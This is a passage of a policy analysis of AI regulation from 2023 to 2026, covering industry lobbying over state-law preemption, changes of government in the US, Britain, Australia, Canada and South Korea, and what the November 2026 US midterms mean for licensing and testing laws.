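After the 2025 comments on the Action Plan, one of the industry's main demands became preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In the spring of 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1, so the companies that wanted preemption lost even though the party more sympathetic to them controlled Congress.

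President Trump then pursued some of the same goals without Congress. His December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed restricting some federal funds for states with "onerous" laws, according to CSIS. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and a state may choose to keep its law and give up the money. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois approved its audit requirement in 2026.

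In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for light federal rules that would override state AI laws. In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed a compromise called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Companies would have one set of duties, and people in every state would get protections that only a few states had introduced.

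Khan's main objection is that Congress could override the state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop tests for loss of control and for AI systems that improve themselves. Companies could then escape working state rules before the federal ones were ready. Congress could avoid most of this problem by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

Preemption has also made federal legislation harder to pass. The draft Great American AI Act combined new federal duties with limits on state laws, and groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors of the narrower FRONTIER Act later disagreed about state laws too. A company that sincerely supports a federal safety law can still help delay it by insisting on a condition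 that many legislators reject.

### What opposition changed

The best evidence of company influence comes from changes to particular clauses. Wiener made many of the changes to SB 1047 that Anthropic had requested. Trump shortened the early-access period in his June 2026 order after some industry officials asked for less, moving much of the way towards their request.

Strong opposition also preceded the removal of compulsory audits from New York's RAISE Act, but the public record does not show who persuaded California's legislature to drop a similar requirement from SB 53. Industry's influence on Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is harder to judge than its influence on either change, because large companies had asked for the veto, but Newsom also gave his own reasons and other Democrats opposed the bill.

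| Measure | Companies' position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licence, 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft publicly proposed one | Congress passed none |
| Gladstone's compute cap, 2024 | Little public lobbying, since Congress was not close to adopting it | Not adopted |
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought changes | Weakened, then vetoed |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption | The Senate removed it |
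| Law to strengthen the federal testing centre | OpenAI and Anthropic supported a stronger centre | Bills still pending in late 2026 |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic supported it | Became law |
| Export order on two models, 2026 | Anthropic objected | Took effect immediately and lasted 18 days |

The early licence proposal and the compute cap failed even though there was no organised public campaign against them. Companies may have worked against licensing in private, and Wei and colleagues note that many supported regulation more strongly in public than in private. Members of Congress may also have avoided proposals they expected the industry to fight. Both are plausible, but they make it hard to disprove that industry opposition explains the outcome, because lobbying and its absence would each count as evidence of industry power.

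Company support did not guarantee that a measure became law either. By late 2026 Congress had still not written the testing centre into law, although leading laboratories and legislators from both parties wanted to strengthen it. If companies controlled AI policy, this inexpensive measure should have passed easily. Company support probably helped SB 53 more, because Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier and could now sign one that a leading developer accepted.

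Opposition was most effective when companies had time to negotiate the text, as they did with SB 1047 and the June 2026 order. Anthropic had no such chance when the Commerce Department sent its export letter, and could argue for changes only after switching off the models.

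## How far changes of government explain the choices

A rival party took power in Britain in July 2024 and in the United States in January 2025, while the governing parties in Australia and Canada stayed the same. If changes of government explain AI policy, British rules should have become stricter and American ones looser, and policy in the other two countries should have continued roughly as before. Only the American prediction was even partly correct.

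### What the revocation of Biden's order ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so a successor can cancel it with a signature. Three days later Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI.

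The biggest loss was the duty to report large training runs, which lapsed because the Commerce Department had not finished the rule that would have made it permanent. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on federal agencies' own use of AI. The new rules did more to encourage adoption but still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and carry out extra checks on high-impact uses.

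Much of the rest survived because it did not depend on the order. The Commerce Department had set up the safety institute by its own decision, and OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their testing agreements with the institute. NIST had written its general guidance on managing AI risks under a 2020 statute. Agencies had also finished many of the order's one-off tasks, including NTIA's study of open weights, so these no longer depended on it.

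The Trump administration changed the language of AI policy more than some of its aims. As CSIS points out, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized "red tape" but also called for research into controlling AI systems and for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. CSIS considers these two proposals a continuation of earlier American policy, though it found few details of how the administration would carry them out.

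No licensing bill advanced under Biden, so the revocation cannot explain why the United States has no licensing law. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives in 2023 and 2024, which would have made such a bill hard to pass, but the Senate's Democratic leaders did not pursue one either.

Binding measures also remained possible after Trump's return. His administration took office promising deregulation, but its June 2026 export order went further than any measure Biden had applied to a finished model. Mythos appears to have changed the administration's view of the risks more than any election had.

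### Labour's promised bill

Britain is a better test because its change of government should have made regulation more likely. In early 2024 the Conservatives argued that binding duties for developers might eventually be necessary but that it was too soon to impose them. Labour's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election on 4 July with a majority of more than 170 seats, so the opposition could not have blocked a bill.

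The promise weakened within two weeks. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, and listed no bill. In November 2024 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would follow in the next year. It would have made companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the safety institute independent of his department.

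In early 2025 ministers reportedly postponed the bill to stay in line with the new administration in Washington. By that summer they were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed the work again. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and the government listed no frontier AI bill in its AI policy update that September. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* records that the delay frustrated members of the House of Lords and that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a new AI bill.

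The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he argued Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on material without permission can be sued by the owners, but the law does not forbid training the model.

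Narayan's argument would be a poor reason to drop the bill even if he were right about copyright. Labour's promise was about safety, and a company can train a dangerous model in California and still offer it to British customers.

Dependence on American companies is a more plausible reason for the delay. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own and needs quick access to foreign models, partly for its cyber defences. She cites GovAI research which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Access is therefore a real concern, but Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so such a law can't have caused those delays or refusals. Even if the AI Act explained the whole difference between Britain and the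 EU, it would account for four releases in every hundred.

#### A clause in a cyber security bill

The government has since moved towards a narrower power. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details through regulations after consulting industry.

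Commentators disagree about how much the amendment would allow. Smith thinks officials could inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, order developers to test their models, and penalise those that refused. She explains that a developer could come under the bill if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. But Jack Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that companies would not have to report near misses. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with an answer.

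Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules, and Smith was criticising the lack of parliamentary scrutiny. The eventual regulations may make clear which of them is closer to the truth. Either way, the clause concerns cyber security and does not require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The bill had not yet become law at the start of December.

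Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar complaint about the measures Narayan announced in October. She said they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

#### International agreement first

Burnham became much more interested in AI in late November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning from the AI Security Institute. He told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he wants other countries to accept: that people can step in when an AI system goes wrong, that developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI is kept from people who would misuse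 it.

He hopes to agree these principles as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The announcement mentions the cyber bill but no bill on frontier models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government wanted international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at home.

Burnham has a reasonable case for seeking a global agreement first, since the companies that worry him most are American and Chinese. But the European Union imposed duties on the same American companies without waiting for one. The G20 summit is in November 2027, more than three years after Labour made its promise. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, so if the talks take longer than planned, ministers will have little time left to pass a law.

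The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* notes that AI seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office, and that his priorities could change again. Labour's failure to legislate therefore probably had less to do with a change of principle than with the low priority ministers gave the bill until recently.

### Australia and Canada, where the governing party stayed

Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in September 2024. The guardrails would have applied to AI in high-risk settings and to advanced general-purpose models whose uses nobody could fully foresee. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to manage risks, test systems before use, monitor them afterwards, keep records, allow human control, and show through their own or an outside assessment that they complied. The government asked whether it should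 amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a separate AI act.

The Australian government published ten proposed mandatory guardrails and a voluntary standard with ten guardrails on the same day. Nine of the ten were almost the same in both, which makes Australia an unusually clean comparison of binding and voluntary rules under the same government. The voluntary version was available immediately and became the basis for later guidance, but the mandatory version never reached Parliament as a bill.

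Australia's Labor government won the May 2025 election with a larger majority, so a lack of votes in the lower house cannot explain why it later dropped the mandatory guardrails for AI. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws already covered the risks. The government dropped them in its National AI Plan of 2 December and said it would rely mainly on existing laws. A week earlier it had announced an AI safety institute with A$29.9 million in funding.

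Australia's Labor Party stayed in power after the 2025 election, but Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed mandatory AI guardrails, lost his place in the cabinet. His successor, Tim Ayres, published the plan that dropped them. A new minister can therefore have much the same effect as a new government, although the Productivity Commission's advice suggests that Husic would also have faced strong resistance.

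Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, in a larger bill that also covered privacy. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm, with heavy fines for violations. It left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, which critics thought gave ministers too much discretion. In late 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems.

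The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had the Governor General end the session of Parliament. Ending the session automatically killed every unfinished government bill. The Canadian safety institute, which had opened two months earlier, did not need legislation and continued its work.

Trudeau's departure ended the act, but it does not explain why his party did not revive it. Mark Carney succeeded him as Liberal leader, won the election in April 2025 and could have reintroduced the bill. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that year that the old bill would not return in the same form and that he wanted less emphasis on regulation. The bill had also progressed slowly for two and a half years before Trudeau resigned.

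### Testing the explanation

In a fifth country, South Korea, a binding law took effect as planned despite a change of government. The opposition's Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025, about halfway between the passage of the AI Basic Act and its starting date.

| Country | Change of governing party | Binding rules for AI | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 2025 | The new president ended the federal reporting duty; no licensing bill had advanced before | Continued under new names |
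| Britain | July 2024 | Labour promised a law but had not introduced it by early December 2026 | Continued, with more money |
| Australia | None | The government proposed mandatory guardrails in 2024 and dropped them in 2025 | Announced in November 2025 |
| Canada | None, but a new prime minister in March 2025 | The bill lapsed in January 2025 | Continued |
| South Korea | June 2025 | The law took effect on schedule | Continued |

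The American reporting duty shows that an election can end a measure based on a president's instructions. If Biden's party had kept the White House, the Commerce Department would probably have finished the rule. A South Korean president could not have cancelled the AI Basic Act that way.

Strict rules can fail without a change of government. Licensing made no progress in Washington while Biden was president, and Australia's governing party abandoned the guardrails it had proposed. Strict rules can also survive a change of government, or follow one. South Korea elected a new president and kept its law, and Trump's administration imposed on two models a control that Biden's had never attempted. In Britain, a party that wanted regulation came to power but did not introduce it.

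None of these countries had a licensing law for frontier models that a new government could have repealed, so the last step relies on other binding rules. A licensing law might have been a more tempting target, but abolishing an agency that approves models would still have required new legislation.

Trump's election may also have weakened support for regulation in other countries. Britain and Australia retreated from regulation after his victory, and British ministers reportedly delayed their bill because of it. This explanation is harder to dismiss than one based only on each country's own change of government, but South Korea and the European Union were also exposed to American pressure and still put their laws into effect.

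### The midterms of November 2026

The Democrats won control of the US Congress on 3 November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump remains president until January 2029.

#### What voters said about AI

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major one. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that the combined figure was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans. In the same poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

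These answers do not show that voters wanted licensing. People worry about data centres because of electricity prices, water and land as well as AI, and someone who wants cheaper electricity may have no opinion on who should approve a frontier model. Crowell & Moring counted more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres, none of which would require models to be tested. The economy also mattered more to voters than data centres did. CBS News (2026) found that voters who thought the economy was bad supported the Democrats. In *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), CBS News reported that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Most Republican voters opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican.

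Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records strongly in favour of AI, but this means little without knowing how many Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Newsweek's comparison of the parties is more informative. On a scale from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (enthusiastic), Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while the parties were close on AI safety and regulation. A bill about testing models may therefore have a better chance of Republican votes than a bill against data centres.

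An October survey cited in National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* offers more direct evidence that voters want rules. In it, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, but the figure does not show how many of them would choose licensing over compulsory testing or stronger liability.

#### What the new majorities propose

Democrats plan bills on independent testing of advanced AI, companies' liability for harm, and the cost of data centres to electricity customers (Reuters, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, Claims Journal, 2026). Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate, named electricity costs as a priority. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee responsible for much of AI policy, wants NIST to write enforceable safety standards and wants independent auditors to check models before release.

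Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer if its AI system caused harm by doing something unlawful for a person to do. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party cannot wait until the 2028 election to act. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, wants an agency with enforcement powers like the Food and Drug Administration's. On the first day of the new Congress, Yassamin Ansari, a representative from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI development.

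Democrats have not agreed on licensing. National Law Review lists it, along with federal charters, among the subjects that divide them, and Cantwell's audits would not necessarily give officials the power to block a release. A Democratic majority makes committees more likely to debate licensing, but supporters of licensing first have to persuade other Democrats.

#### What Trump can still block

Trump responded to the results by posting a picture of a cap that read "VETO", according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. The table also includes the Senate's 60-vote threshold and assumes that every member votes, that all Democrats agree, and that they hold 259 House seats.

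| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four Republican senators might support a moderate bill, especially one like the FRONTIER Act, which already has sponsors from both parties. Finding 11 who would defy their own president is much harder. Democrats could attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find politically hard to veto, but he could still refuse to sign it.

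He has left some room for a deal. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that Democrats "have to come to us" but that he was open to good ideas. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that a law was much more likely than people expected. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 did not build enough support, so an incident would probably have to cause more visible harm to do so.

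Even after signing a law, Trump would appoint the officials who enforced it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, his Commerce Secretary would decide whether to issue an emergency order. A law that requires companies to act by a fixed date would leave him less discretion than one that gives officials a power they may choose not to use.

From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and summon executives to testify, and Trump cannot veto their investigations. They could examine the White House's unpublished testing framework. They could also use subpoenas to back requests like the one House Democrats made in October, when they asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of discovering them.

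State laws don't need Trump's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of government in six more states, and they think states may act faster than Congress. Trump's administration can challenge state laws in court, but his allies will find it harder to pass a federal law that overrides them. The midterms may therefore lead to stricter rules in some states well before Congress agrees on national rules.
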